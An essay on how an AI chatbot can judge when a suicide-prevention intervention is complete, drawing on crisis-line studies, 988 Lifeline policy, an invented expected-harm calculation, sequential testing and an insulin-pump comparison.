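# How an AI agent should decide that a protective intervention is complete

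## What it means to finish a protective intervention

A protective intervention is action to keep a person from serious harm, and it runs from the first response to the last planned contact. Crisis lines have long done this for people at risk of suicide. AI agents now do some of it too, most often chatbots whose users disclose suicidal thoughts in an otherwise ordinary conversation. Whoever intervenes must eventually judge whether the danger has passed, someone else has taken over, or the work must continue.

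Suppose a student doing algebra problems with a chatbot late in the evening writes that she has been thinking about killing herself. The chatbot stops the algebra, asks her about it and gives her the number of a crisis line. They talk for ten minutes about a break-up, and she mentions that her sister is asleep in the next room. Then she writes, "I'm fine now, thanks. Can we do question 6?" The chatbot can go back to the algebra, ask once more how safe she is, or keep urging her to call someone.

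If the chatbot treats the matter as finished, that is *closure*, the decision to end the intervention whether or not the danger has passed. *Resolution* is a real change in the situation that ends the acute danger. Her message fits resolution, but she might write the same thing if she were embarrassed, tired of the questions, or had made up her mind. *Handover* is the transfer of responsibility to a person or service that has confirmed it has taken over, which hasn't happened here. A phone number is only a referral, and the sister doesn't know about the situation. The chatbot doesn't yet have any *verified condition*, meaning a fact about the person's safety that somebody has confirmed, not just promised or assumed.

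*Premature closure* is closure while the acute danger remains and nobody else has taken over. It leaves the person alone with the danger while the helper believes otherwise. Trained people make this error too. Brian Mishara and colleagues listened in on 2,611 calls to crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. Their study is part of the background to the *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), from the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline). In 33 calls a suicide attempt was clearly under way. Helpers sent emergency services in six, and eight callers stopped or changed their minds. In the other 19 the researchers heard nothing to suggest that the danger had eased, though they could not know what happened afterwards. One caller grew less and less coherent over an hour, and the helper told her to call back later and hung up.

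An *over-extended intervention* continues after it has stopped helping, and harms the person or others. If the chatbot answers question 6 with a fourth plea to ring a hotline, the student may learn not to mention suicide there again. On a crisis line the harm can be much greater, because a counsellor who keeps escalating may send police to someone's door. 988 Lifeline (2024) explains why its centres sometimes do this, but concedes that the impact of involuntary hospitalisation and the questionable value of a police response are well known. It keeps the option partly because people who contact a suicide-prevention service are typically still ambivalent about dying. In *The Problem With 988* (2024), the peer-support organisation Trans Lifeline argues from surveys and interviews with help-seekers that interventions without consent should end altogether.

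### A crisis-line contact from start to finish

The supplemental guide to the 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets out three phases for counsellors' work: connection and immediate safety; listening, clarifying and planning; and wrapping up and offering follow-up. These phases break down into about seven steps.

The counsellor starts by making contact, which means answering the call and working towards an alliance in which the caller helps to secure their own safety. In 2010 the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline warned that callers hang up on counsellors who lecture, and that counsellors who only listen can leave callers without help and misjudge how severe the risk is.

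Assessment comes within roughly the first five minutes, or the first five to seven messages in a chat. The counsellor has to find out whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The second question matters because an attempt already in progress may need a response before the conversation can continue.

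The counsellor then tries to reduce the immediate danger. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) uses counsellors' reports on 491 calls to eight centres in which they had judged the caller to be at imminent risk. On 43.6% of the calls, the caller agreed to take immediate steps to lower the risk, such as working on a safety plan. The caller agreed to involve another person on 25.5% and to get rid of the means of suicide on 13.2%. Counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration on 24.6%. On 39.1%, they judged that the risk had fallen enough during the call to make a rescue unnecessary. This last figure is the closest the study comes to a resolution rate, and it relies on the opinion of the counsellor who had just handled the call.

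A *safety plan* is a short, agreed list of steps, contacts and ways to make the surroundings safer, for use if the crisis returns in the hours and weeks after the call. The 988 version covers warning signs, coping strategies, distractions, personal and professional supports, and a safe environment.

Before closing, the counsellor checks the risk of self-harm again. One volunteer manual, *wellness check criteria*, has responders ask about the likelihood of self-harm at the start and again when the support ends. The second check is worthwhile even after a call that seemed to go well. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that, in the research behind its standards, a caller's intent to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of later suicidality. The paper adds that people's ratings of their own risk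 may be more accurate than clinicians' judgements, so it is worth asking directly, even if the caller has already said "I'm fine now".

The conversation closes only then. But 988 Lifeline's *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* acknowledges that some counsellors quickly end a contact they take for a prank or an abuse of the service, even if it may be too soon.

The last step is *follow-up contact*, a call, message or letter after closure to check on the person or show continued concern. The 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) requires centres to offer two follow-up conversations to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. The first should take place 24 to 72 hours after the original contact, and centres must try at least three times to reach the person. *988 Requirements for Follow Up* (2025),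 from the crisis-service provider Behavioral Health Link, says that one of those attempts should be on a different day, and that the call should include reassessing suicide risk and reviewing the safety plan. The 988 Lifeline's *Establish Clear Program Protocols* directs centres to set a maximum number of attempts, typically three to five, and a maximum duration.

On a crisis line, the intervention often continues after the call ends. A counsellor can hang up with some doubt left because somebody will ring the person again in a day or two. Most chatbots can't follow up like this, so the decision about when to close matters much more.

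### Imminent risk, and what has to happen before the call ends

All of this depends on whether a person is judged to be at *imminent risk*, meaning likely to attempt suicide very soon unless someone acts. The Lifeline requires a "close temporal connection" between the person's present state and actions that could lead to suicide. A counsellor may conclude that the risk is imminent when someone states both a desire and an intent to die and has the capability to carry it out. The Lifeline's committee borrowed the phrase from Australia's aviation safety authority and deliberately set no number of hours. In its example, a woman who says she will end her life on her birthday later this week may be in no danger for the next 24 hours and still be at imminent risk.

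Desire, intent and capability come from the 2007 standards of Joiner and colleagues. Desire includes wishing to die and feeling trapped, hopeless or a burden. Capability covers such things as access to means, past attempts and current intoxication. Intent shows in a plan, preparations or a plain statement. Against these the counsellor weighs buffers, such as people close by, plans for the future and a real connection with the helper. The standards combine them like this:

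| What the counsellor finds | Strong buffers | Weak buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Desire, capability and intent | High risk | High risk |
| Desire with either capability or intent | Moderate, needs regular monitoring | About as high as with all three |
| Capability or intent (or both), no desire | May be moderate, needs regular monitoring | More serious, needs active intervention |
| Desire alone | Typically low | Typically low |

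The algebra student has disclosed desire, but the chatbot has learnt nothing about her capability or intent, so it can't place her in the table. Her saying she feels fine doesn't change that.

The scheme is a reasoned consensus that has had little direct testing. Joiner and colleagues said that nobody had evaluated the framework itself, and nine years later Gould and colleagues knew of no empirical test of how its parts contribute to imminent risk. The psychiatrist Robert Simon had argued in 2006 that no known risk factors predict suicide in the short term. In 2007 data from four centres, the share of calls that led to an emergency dispatch varied from 0.5% at one to 8.5% at another, and different mixes of callers may explain only some of that variation. The *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) from Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that administers 988, still describes the concept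 as needing refinement. An AI agent built on this definition would inherit these uncertainties.

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets out what counsellors must do before a call ends. They must ask about suicide in every conversation, and complete a safety assessment if the person has had recent thoughts of it. If the person has taken action today, they must find out whether an attempt is in progress. When risk is imminent, they must work with the person towards the least invasive step that can ensure safety, and may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort.

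The policy lacks a *stopping rule*, a rule fixed in advance for what evidence is enough to close the intervention. The nearest thing is a recommended measure in the 2010 policy, in which the counsellor obtains the caller's agreement to act, and immediate intent to die gives way to "actions and plans intended to enhance the Caller's personal care and safety". That's a fair description of resolution, but it leaves the counsellor to decide when the change is real.

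The rules on handover are much firmer, because sending help does not guarantee that it reaches the caller. LifeNet, a New York centre, traced the calls for which it had sent emergency services between 1997 and 2004, and found that 31.6% did not end with the person being taken to hospital. Responders may fail to find the caller, or the caller may persuade them that it was a mistake. Yet before the 2010 policy took effect, only 54% of centres checked whether responders had made contact, and a few directors said they had not thought of the caller as their responsibility once the emergency call was over. Centres must now confirm contact after every emergency dispatch, or document their failed efforts. They can stay on the line until they hear help arrive, or ring the emergency room. Even then, the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline pointed out, the caller's suicide risk may not have been properly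 assessed, because a police officer at the door may have no training in judging it.

The 2007 standards covered only how to judge risk, and the imminent-risk policy added how to respond to it. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) replaced both with a single document, which the network revised in 2024. Desire, intent, capability and buffers all remain, but the opening questions have changed. The 2007 standards recommended three, about suicidal thoughts now, thoughts in the past two months, and past attempts. The two current questions cover the last few days and today, and past attempts come up later, in the full assessment. The current version also puts more weight on a shared plan for safety than on assigning a level of risk, and it requires follow-up, which the network only recommended in 2010. It no longer uses the term "active rescue" for sending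 help without consent. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that functionally the new policy is "not that different".

### Acute and long-term risk

Acute risk is the danger of suicide in the next hours or days. Long-term risk is a person's raised chance of suicide over months and years, from causes such as recurrent illness or earlier attempts. The committee behind the 2007 standards decided at the outset that crisis work calls for assessing acute risk, partly because a conversation can change it. In an hour, a counsellor can help someone move the means of suicide out of reach, wake a relative, or get through the worst of the night, but can't cure their depression, pay their rent, or undo an earlier attempt.

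In the research behind the standards, 43.2% of suicidal callers still expressed suicidal thoughts a few weeks after their call, and nearly 3% had made an attempt since. This return of suicidal thoughts or behaviour after an intervention has closed is called *recurrence*, and it doesn't by itself prove that the counsellor closed too early. If a service waited for long-term risk to disappear, it would never close an intervention, but it can pass the long-term need on to others. 988 Lifeline's *Guidance for Supporting Familiar Individuals*, about people who contact the line often, encourages counsellors to connect them, with their consent, to the professionals already treating them. In Crisis Now, a 988 manager named Stone describes follow-up as filling the gap until the next step, such as a first appointment or getting the utilities restored.

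This limits what a chatbot can honestly say. It may be able to say truthfully, "It sounds as if tonight has become safer," but even a trained counsellor couldn't know enough to promise, "You're safe now."

### How an AI agent's position differs

A telephone counsellor can't see the caller, but can ring back, send a mobile team, or ask a supervisor, who must be reachable at all hours. Even before the 2010 policy required centres to have some way of tracing calls, 91% had caller ID. An AI agent usually can't see the person, call them or send anyone. Its nearest human equivalent is a counsellor who can't trace a call. An earlier evaluation by Gould's group found eight callers in the act of harming themselves to whom centres could send no help because they couldn't trace the calls.

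It is also harder to tell when a chatbot conversation has ended than when a caller has hung up. A chatbot user can stop typing and come back in ten minutes or three weeks, and the silence in between could mean sleep, a flat battery or an emergency. Human text services have partly addressed this with time limits, such as the Veterans Crisis Line's 15-minute silence rule and those at the UK text line Shout. AI companies write their own policies.

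The conversation may also move to homework and back. This hardly ever happens on a crisis line, where a counsellor usually loses contact with a caller who wants to stop talking about suicide. The difference is partly an advantage, because the chatbot can help with question 6 without closing the intervention. It could ask its one direct question about safety, help with the algebra, and return to the subject if the student's messages give it reason to.

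Whether an agent remembers earlier conversations depends on the product and the user's settings. An agent that does can ask the next day how the night went. Without memory, an agent will treat a recurrence as a first disclosure, and the earlier safety plan is lost unless the user kept a copy.

Most of the evidence on outcomes comes from human services for suicidal people, so applying it to AI is an inference. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) reports interviews with 437 suicidal callers. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Those callers had spoken to a person, and their ratings were closely tied to how well that person had engaged with them. Among people in crisis, intent to die at the end of a call predicts later suicidality, and this may well hold whether they talked to a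 person or an AI. There is less reason to assume that talking to a chatbot lowers that intent as much as talking to a counsellor does.

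## The theory of when to stop

The chatbot in the algebra conversation is making a decision under uncertainty, because it has to end the intervention or continue it without knowing for certain whether the student is safe.

Let p be the probability that the danger remains, b the harm that continuing would prevent if the danger remains, and c the burden of continuing. Stopping has an expected harm of p × b, while continuing imposes c whether or not the danger remains. So the agent should continue while p × b is greater than c, and may stop once p falls below c ÷ b.

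b and c can be measured in any unit, as long as it's the same for both. b is only the harm that continuing would prevent, not the whole harm of a suicide. A fifth message with the same hotline number may prevent almost no harm, even if the danger is severe. In that case the agent should stop repeating the number, but p is as high as before, so the agent should look for something more useful to do.

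Resolution lowers p in the rule. Handover lowers b, because the chatbot's messages can avert little further harm once a crisis team has confirmed that it is with the person. A referral alone lowers neither p nor b.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, they have talked for a while, and the probability that acute danger remains is 20%. Continuing would avert 40 units of harm if the danger is real and cause 1 unit of harm either way, so the chatbot should end the conversation only when the probability falls below 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%.

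The user now writes, "I'm OK now." This message would come from 90% of people who are safe and 60% of people who are still in danger. In 1,000 such conversations, 800 people are safe and 200 are in danger, so 720 safe people and 120 people in danger would send it. Of those 840 senders, 120 are in danger, or about 14%.

Next the chatbot asks whether anyone can confirm that things are calmer. Suppose a friend who is with the user confirms it for 80% of people who are safe and 10% of those in danger. Of the 588 people whose friend confirms it, 12 are in danger, so p falls to about 2%. If the user goes silent instead, as 30% of people who are safe and 40% of those in danger do, p rises to about 18%.

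| What the chatbot has learnt | In danger | Safe | p | p × b (continue if above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% | 8.0 |
| "I'm OK now" | 120 | 720 | 14% | 5.7 |
| "I'm OK now", then silence | 48 | 216 | 18% | 7.3 |
| "I'm OK now", then a friend confirms | 12 | 576 | 2% | 0.8 |

The agent is justified in closing only after the friend's confirmation. The strength of a piece of evidence is measured by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how common the evidence is among people in danger divided by how common it is among people who are safe. To lower the probability of danger from 20% to 2.5%, the evidence has to favour safety by about ten to one. "I'm OK now" favours safety by only 1.5 to one, the friend's confirmation by eight to one, and the two together by twelve to one.

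Even then, the chatbot closes conversations with 12 people who are still in danger. This is acceptable under the rule because closing all 588 conversations causes 480 units of expected harm, while continuing them causes 588. Anyone who finds those 12 unacceptable probably thinks that b should be higher. At b = 50, the threshold drops to 2% and the chatbot should continue, though only by a narrow margin.

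The friend's word carries this much weight only if the friend can see the user and tells the agent directly that the user is safe. A user who is still in danger could just as easily type "my friend says I'm fine", so that message is little better evidence than "I'm OK now".

### Asking the same question three times

An agent could try to reach the threshold by repeating its question. If each "I'm OK now" were independent evidence, three would lower p from 20% to about 7%, and six would lower it to below 2.5%. The agent could then end the intervention without learning anything from anyone else.

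The answers aren't independent, because whatever made someone hide the danger the first time is still there a minute later. Suppose that, among people who have said they are OK once, 98% of those who are safe and 95% of those in danger say it again when asked. Two more reassurances then lower p only from 14.3% to 13.5%. If the person instead changes their answer the next time they are asked, p rises from 14.3% to 29%. Asking again is useful mainly because the person might answer differently, and repeating the same words to someone already tired of the question is a poor way to get a different answer.

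NHS England's guidance for mental health practitioners, *Staying safe from suicide*, warns against closed questions such as "Can you keep yourself safe?" and suggests asking what is on the person's mind about suicide at the moment. An open question is harder to deflect, and the answer may give the agent something to follow up, such as who is in the house.

### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a general method for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. He was working at Columbia University to make industrial quality control more efficient. Inspectors normally decided in advance how many items to test from a batch. In Wald's sequential test, the inspector checks one item at a time and multiplies together the likelihood ratios so far. If the product rises above an upper bound, the inspector rejects the batch. If it falls below a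 lower bound, the inspector accepts it. Otherwise, the inspector tests another item.

The bounds depend on how often the inspector will tolerate each kind of error. If α is the chance of rejecting a good batch and β the chance of accepting a bad one, the upper bound is about (1 − β) ÷ α and the lower bound about β ÷ (1 − α). With α at 10% and β at 9%, the lower bound is one-tenth, close to what the chatbot needed above. Cutting β to 1% lowers it to one-ninetieth, so the inspector needs much stronger evidence to accept a batch. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

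For the chatbot, the lower bound is the probability of danger below which it may close, and the upper bound is the probability above which it should try to get emergency help. Suppose that sending help without consent does 20 units of harm and would avert a further 40 if the danger is real. By the same rule, the upper bound is 50%. At 14% or 18%, the chatbot should keep gathering information rather than close or try to get emergency help.

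Wald's proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the true state stays the same during sampling. Repeated reassurances aren't independent, and suicidal states change. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) compares two ways of tracking people's suicidal thoughts in real time. The estimated duration of a severe state of suicidal desire was 9.5 hours with traditional assessments and 1.4 hours with much more frequent ones. A state that short can end during a conversation and return after it, so a low p at midnight is weak evidence about the person's state the next morning.

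### How much a denial is worth

The invented figures of 60% and 90% are close to what researchers have measured. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies of about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. Of those who died, 59% had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment, compared with 86% of those who didn't die. With these figures, p falls from 20% to about 15%. In studies outside psychiatric care, the figures were 78% and 96%, which would lower p only to 17%.

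The results varied widely, and many of the studies followed people for years. Some people who expressed no suicidal thoughts may well have had none at the time. McHugh and colleagues point out that the thoughts probably emerged closer to when these people died.

A review of 22 studies by the psychologist Joseph Obegi covers much shorter gaps. According to Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021), he found that roughly half of the people who died by suicide, and about 30% of those who attempted it, had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month before. In one study, nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Obegi blames the way professionals ask, and says patients fear shame and hospitalisation. Some people in the app study may have told the truth both times, because suicidal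 thoughts can pass quickly. If people do disclose more to an app than to an interviewer, a chatbot might get more honest answers than a counsellor, but that study did not test a chatbot.

It would help to know what other signs distinguish false denials of suicidal thoughts from true ones. Berman, in *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, examined the records of 157 patients who had died by suicide and compared those who denied suicidal thoughts when last asked with those who admitted them. Most of the 157 had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, and most were anxious or agitated and sleeping badly. But all of them had died, so the records can't show how often the same signs occur in patients who deny suicidal thoughts and live.

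A widely quoted British figure has the same gap. *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's national inquiry into suicide by mental health patients, reports that clinicians had seen little or no immediate risk at the last contact in 81% of cases. Nearly half of the patients who died had been in contact with services within the previous week. NHS England calls this the "low-risk paradox" and takes it as a sign that sorting people by risk doesn't work.

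The 81% alone can't show that. Suicide is rare even among patients, at 35.5 per 100,000 users of mental health services in England in 2023. Most deaths could therefore come from the low-risk group even if clinicians judged risk fairly well, because the group is so large. How much a "low risk" judgement should lower p also depends on how often clinicians make it about patients who survive.

None of these studies examined exactly the chatbot's situation, in which a person discloses suicidal thoughts and minutes later says the thoughts have passed. The closest evidence comes from crisis lines, where callers' intent to die at the end of the call predicted how they fared later.

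### How poorly risk factors predict suicide

Research suggests that an agent would gain little by considering the person's history as well as their words. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research on predicting suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and it had not improved over that time. In a later summary, Franklin and Ribeiro put random guessing at 50% accuracy and the best known risk factors at not much more than 60%.

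Most of those studies tested one factor at a time over about ten years. In Medical Xpress' *After decades of research, science is no better able to predict suicidal behaviors* (2016), Franklin says that few scientists would expect a single measurement of hopelessness to predict suicide over the next decade. He says scientists would expect a sudden rise in hopelessness to put, for example, an elderly widower in poor health who has attempted suicide before in danger for some hours, days or weeks. The studies hadn't tested such short-term combinations of factors, so their failure is little evidence about whether someone can judge the danger tonight.

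Franklin and Ribeiro put their hopes in machine learning, which can combine hundreds of factors, and cited a forthcoming study with about 90% accuracy. Later results have mostly fallen short of those hopes. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group over time, the algorithms flagged only 45% of the people who later died by suicide. They left 95% of the others unflagged, but suicide is so rare that only about 6% of flagged people died by it.

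Some of the early optimism came from the way researchers chose their samples. Algorithms for predicting self-harm caught 82% of cases in studies that picked out people who had harmed themselves and compared them with others, but only 46% in cohort studies. In the study that Franklin and Ribeiro cited, 63% of the sample had attempted suicide, a far higher share than among any clinic's patients or any chatbot's users.

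A "low risk" result from one of these algorithms has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. In the worked example, it would lower p from 20% to 13%, barely more than "I'm OK now" does. An agent that ends an intervention because a user's profile looks reassuring is relying on evidence about as weak as the user's denial.

### What follows for design

**An agent should require a lower p to close an intervention than to open one.** Opening does some harm of its own, because a question about suicide interrupts the algebra and may embarrass someone who was only quoting a song. If that harm is 1 unit, on top of the 1 for continuing, opening is worthwhile only when p is above 5%. Once the agent has asked, that harm is already done, and it should continue until p is below 2.5%. The gap also keeps the agent from switching in and out of crisis mode whenever p fluctuates around a single threshold.

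Expressing suicidal thoughts is also stronger evidence of risk than not expressing them is of safety. In the studies outside psychiatric care that McHugh and colleagues pooled, people who later died by suicide were over five times as likely as others to have expressed such thoughts (22% against 4%), but most people in both groups had not (78% and 96%). One denial is therefore rarely enough to end an intervention, even though one disclosure can be enough to start it.

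**The agent should keep monitoring the person for a minimum time before ending the intervention.** NHS England says suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and that many people who act on them had not planned to even minutes earlier. The person may send a calm message between two bad spells. Neither the theory nor the evidence here establishes how long the agent should wait, but a chatbot loses little by waiting if it can help with question 6 in the meantime.

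**A scheduled recheck gives the agent a third option.** Testing does the same for a doctor who isn't sure that a patient has a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further testing above the upper one, and tests first in between. A test is worth its risks only if the result could change what the doctor does.

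Suppose a recheck the next day adds a loss of 0.2 units and averts half the harm that continuing would avert. Rechecking is then better than either closing or continuing when p is between 1% and 4%. That range includes the user whose friend has confirmed that things are calmer, so the chatbot should end the conversation but keep the intervention open until the recheck. But a chatbot that can recheck only when the user next writes will miss people who never write again, and they may include those in the most danger.

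One check at a fixed time may not be enough. England now requires mental health services to follow up patients within 72 hours of discharge. In 2013–2016, deaths in the first week after discharge peaked on days 3 and 5; by 2020–2023, they peaked on days 4 and 6. Appleby and colleagues worry that the requirement has postponed some of these deaths without preventing them. Each of the later peaks is only about 20 deaths, so chance may explain some of the shift. Still, an agent that checks on someone again should ask about the next few days as well as how the person feels now.

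**The agent needs a default for when the user stops replying.** A timer that marks every quiet conversation as resolved treats silence like the friend's confirmation. In the example, that confirmation lowers p to 2%, while silence leaves it at 18%. Confusing the two can be fatal, and investigators have examined a death that followed a silence in a text contact. But most silent users have probably gone to bed, so 18% is still far below the 50% that would justify sending help without consent. A sensible default is to leave crisis contacts on the screen, record that the danger is unresolved, and ask about it when the user returns.

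### A comparison with an insulin pump

Some insulin pumps already decide automatically when to end a protective intervention. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much can make it dangerously low. Medtronic's SmartGuard system reads a glucose sensor and stops the insulin before that happens. Stopping the insulin is the protective intervention, and resuming delivery ends it.

The user sets a low limit between 50 and 90 mg/dL. According to Medtronic's *Low sensor settings*, the pump suspends insulin delivery if the glucose reading is no more than 70 mg/dL above that limit and the pump predicts that it will be no more than 20 mg/dL above within 30 minutes. The rule for resuming, in Medtronic's *SmartGuard low management suspend quick reference*, is stricter. Delivery must have been suspended for at least 30 minutes, the reading must be at least 20 mg/dL above the limit, and the pump must predict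 that it will be more than 40 mg/dL above in 30 minutes.

With a limit of 60, the pump therefore stops the insulin on a forecast of 80 or less but needs a forecast above 100 to restart it. This combines a stricter threshold for closing with a minimum observation time. The pump also has a default for missing responses, which is to sound a siren if the user doesn't answer a low-glucose alarm within ten minutes. It suspends insulin for at most two hours, then resumes delivery anyway. Going without insulin is dangerous, so c climbs steeply, and the safer default is to end the intervention. For a chatbot that can wait in the background, c climbs much more slowly.

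Deciding when to stop is far easier for the pump than for a chatbot. The pump tracks only glucose, and Medtronic's *Better diabetes control without the worry of going low* explains that the sensor gives a new reading every five minutes. A user who doubts a reading can check it with a separate blood glucose meter, which Medtronic recommends anyway. The pump also controls the insulin directly and keeps measuring after it resumes delivery, so if it restarts too soon, it can correct the mistake within minutes. A chatbot gets information only when the person chooses to write, and that person may hide how they are doing or tire of being asked. It may never learn that it ended its intervention too early.

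### Can anyone estimate p for one person?

Many clinicians would object that nobody can know p for a particular person, so the calculation relies on a guess. Research on prediction gives them good grounds. Coppersmith, a suicide researcher at Harvard, adds that a result about a group applies to an individual only if people vary over time in the same way as they differ from each other, and past research suggests they don't. The UK's clinical guideline on self-harm, which NHS England quotes, tells practitioners not to use risk scales to decide who should be discharged. An agent that closed a case whenever a score fell below 2.5% would be using the score in almost exactly this way.

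The objection is right about scores, but we can compare pieces of evidence without knowing p. Whatever p is, evidence can lower it much only if people in danger give that evidence far less often than safe people do. With the invented ratios, the chatbot can close on "I'm OK now" alone only if p started below about 4%. If the friend also confirms it, the chatbot can close if p started anywhere up to about 23%. A designer who has no idea whether p is 8% or 20% therefore still knows to look for the friend's confirmation.

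Refusing to estimate p doesn't avoid the decision. If b is 40 times c, an agent that ends the intervention when someone sends "I'm OK now" is acting as though p were under 2.5%. The designer is setting a policy for everyone who will send that message, so group frequencies are the right kind of evidence.

Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering them all effective aftercare, without first sorting them by risk. This fits the rule well, because when a step's drawbacks are very small compared with the harm it might prevent, its threshold is so low that almost everyone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts meets it. A chatbot can therefore offer all of them a safety plan without estimating each person's risk.

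The reply is weaker when the decision is close. If friends wrongly confirmed safety for 20% of people in danger instead of 10%, p would be 4% after the confirmation, and the chatbot should not end the intervention. Nobody has measured how often a friend's confirmation to a chatbot is wrong.

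## Callers' state at the end of a crisis call and in the weeks after

Crisis-line researchers have asked callers how suicidal they felt at the start and end of a call, then phoned them days or months later to find out how they were. These studies are the closest available evidence on what a helper can learn as a conversation ends. The callers spoke to trained people, mostly by telephone, rather than to a chatbot.

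*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) covers calls to eight US centres between March 2003 and July 2004. At the beginning and end of their calls, 1,085 suicidal callers rated their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain. All three fell significantly. Researchers interviewed 380 of these callers (35%) again within three weeks. According to Gould's later summary, hopelessness and pain had continued to fall by then but intent to die had not, and 43.2% of those interviewed had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

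These results suggest that a caller's pain will probably keep easing after the call, but that any intent to die remaining at the end may well persist. That remaining intent was also the strongest predictor of whether callers had suicidal thoughts, made plans or attempted suicide in the following weeks. The fact that a caller seems to be improving may therefore not be enough reason for a counsellor to end the call.

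For the 2025 study, interviewers spoke to 437 suicidal callers to 12 centres, on average 13 days after calls made in 2020 and 2021. Of these, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call, nearly the same rate as 17 years earlier. The interviewers asked only whether the person had had any thoughts of killing themselves, so the figure doesn't distinguish passing thoughts from detailed plans, or thoughts that same night from thoughts 12 days later. Even so, an agent should expect suicidal thoughts to return after many well-handled conversations. Before it closes a conversation, it should ask what the person will do if the thoughts return.

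### Who becomes suicidal again

Gould found that suicidal thoughts recurred much more often in callers who had been closer to acting on them. The thoughts returned in 51.6% of those who said they had been extremely likely to act at the time of the call, compared with 27.9% of those who said they had been not at all likely to. Recurrence was also more common among callers who had a stronger wish to die during the call.

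The interviewers collected these ratings after the call. Someone who was still suicidal two weeks later may have remembered the night of the call as worse than it was, which would exaggerate the difference. The 2007 study doesn't have this problem, because its callers rated their intent during the call. The 51.6% is also a rough figure, because only 31 callers in the newer study put themselves in the "extremely likely" group.

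Recurrence differed nearly as much by current treatment. Suicidal thoughts returned in 50.3% of callers who were seeing a mental health professional and 32.6% of those who were not. Gould suggests that people in treatment may have more chronic and stubborn problems, and nothing in the study suggests that treatment caused the recurrence. Still, a chatbot should be careful about what it infers when a user says "I have a therapist". The therapist may be a great help next week but probably doesn't know about tonight's crisis, so the chatbot has not handed the user over to them.

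Suicidal thoughts were much less common among callers whom counsellors had classed as non-suicidal. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) reports on 1,617 such callers to eight US centres over the same period. Researchers followed up 801 of them, and nearly 12% said they had had suicidal thoughts during the call or since. The classification was therefore informative, but it missed some people who were already suicidal when they rang. The centres never opened cases for these people, so could not have closed those cases too early.

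### Changes during the call and later suicide attempts

Suicidal thoughts are common after a call, and many recurrences never lead to an attempt. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of which callers go on to act. The study followed young people who had called the Beijing Psychological Support Hotline, which serves all of China. Each had planned to act within 72 hours, had attempted suicide in the past two weeks, or had harmed themselves during the call or in the minutes before it.

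Counsellors asked these callers to rate their hopefulness, distress and suicidal intent from 0 to 100 at the start of the call and again at the end. The hotline then phoned them after one day, one week, and one, three, six and 12 months. It reached 1,656 of the 2,000 callers at least once. Of those, 278 (16.8%) attempted suicide during the year, seven of them fatally.

The table shows how often callers acted, depending on what had changed during the call. The percentages come from the study's counts. The *hazard ratio* compares the rates at which the two groups acted over the year, adjusted for factors including age, sex and earlier attempts. A ratio of 0.56 means that callers whose intent had fallen acted at 56% of the rate of the others.

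| Change during the call | Acted later, among those with the change | Acted later, among the rest | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent fell | 14.2% | 19.6% | 0.56 |
| Distress fell | 13.4% | 20.1% | 0.61 |
| Hopefulness rose | 12.5% | 18.4% | Not significant |

Hope may still matter, because the callers who gained it had the lowest rate of later suicidal acts. The adjusted result means only that a rise in hopefulness predicted little more once the researchers accounted for the other factors, which included changes in intent and distress. Only 27% of callers became more hopeful, whereas about half reported less intent or less distress. Wu and colleagues think that one telephone call can seldom make someone hopeful. If so, an agent that waits for the person to sound hopeful will usually wait in vain. Low hopefulness at the start of the call was a clear warning sign, however,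 and was associated with twice the rate of later suicidal acts.

These differences are real but small. Of the callers who later acted, 44% had reported a fall in intent during the call, compared with 54% of those who didn't act. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, which would lower a 20% probability of danger only to 17%. In the invented example, "I'm OK now" was slightly stronger evidence of safety than this.

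This may understate the value of asking about intent. The researchers counted any fall as an improvement, so a drop from 100 to 95 counted as much as one from 100 to 5. Some callers' ratings are missing, which makes the comparison less reliable. The outcome was also a suicidal act at any time in the next year, while a counsellor about to end a call mostly needs to know the caller's risk that night.

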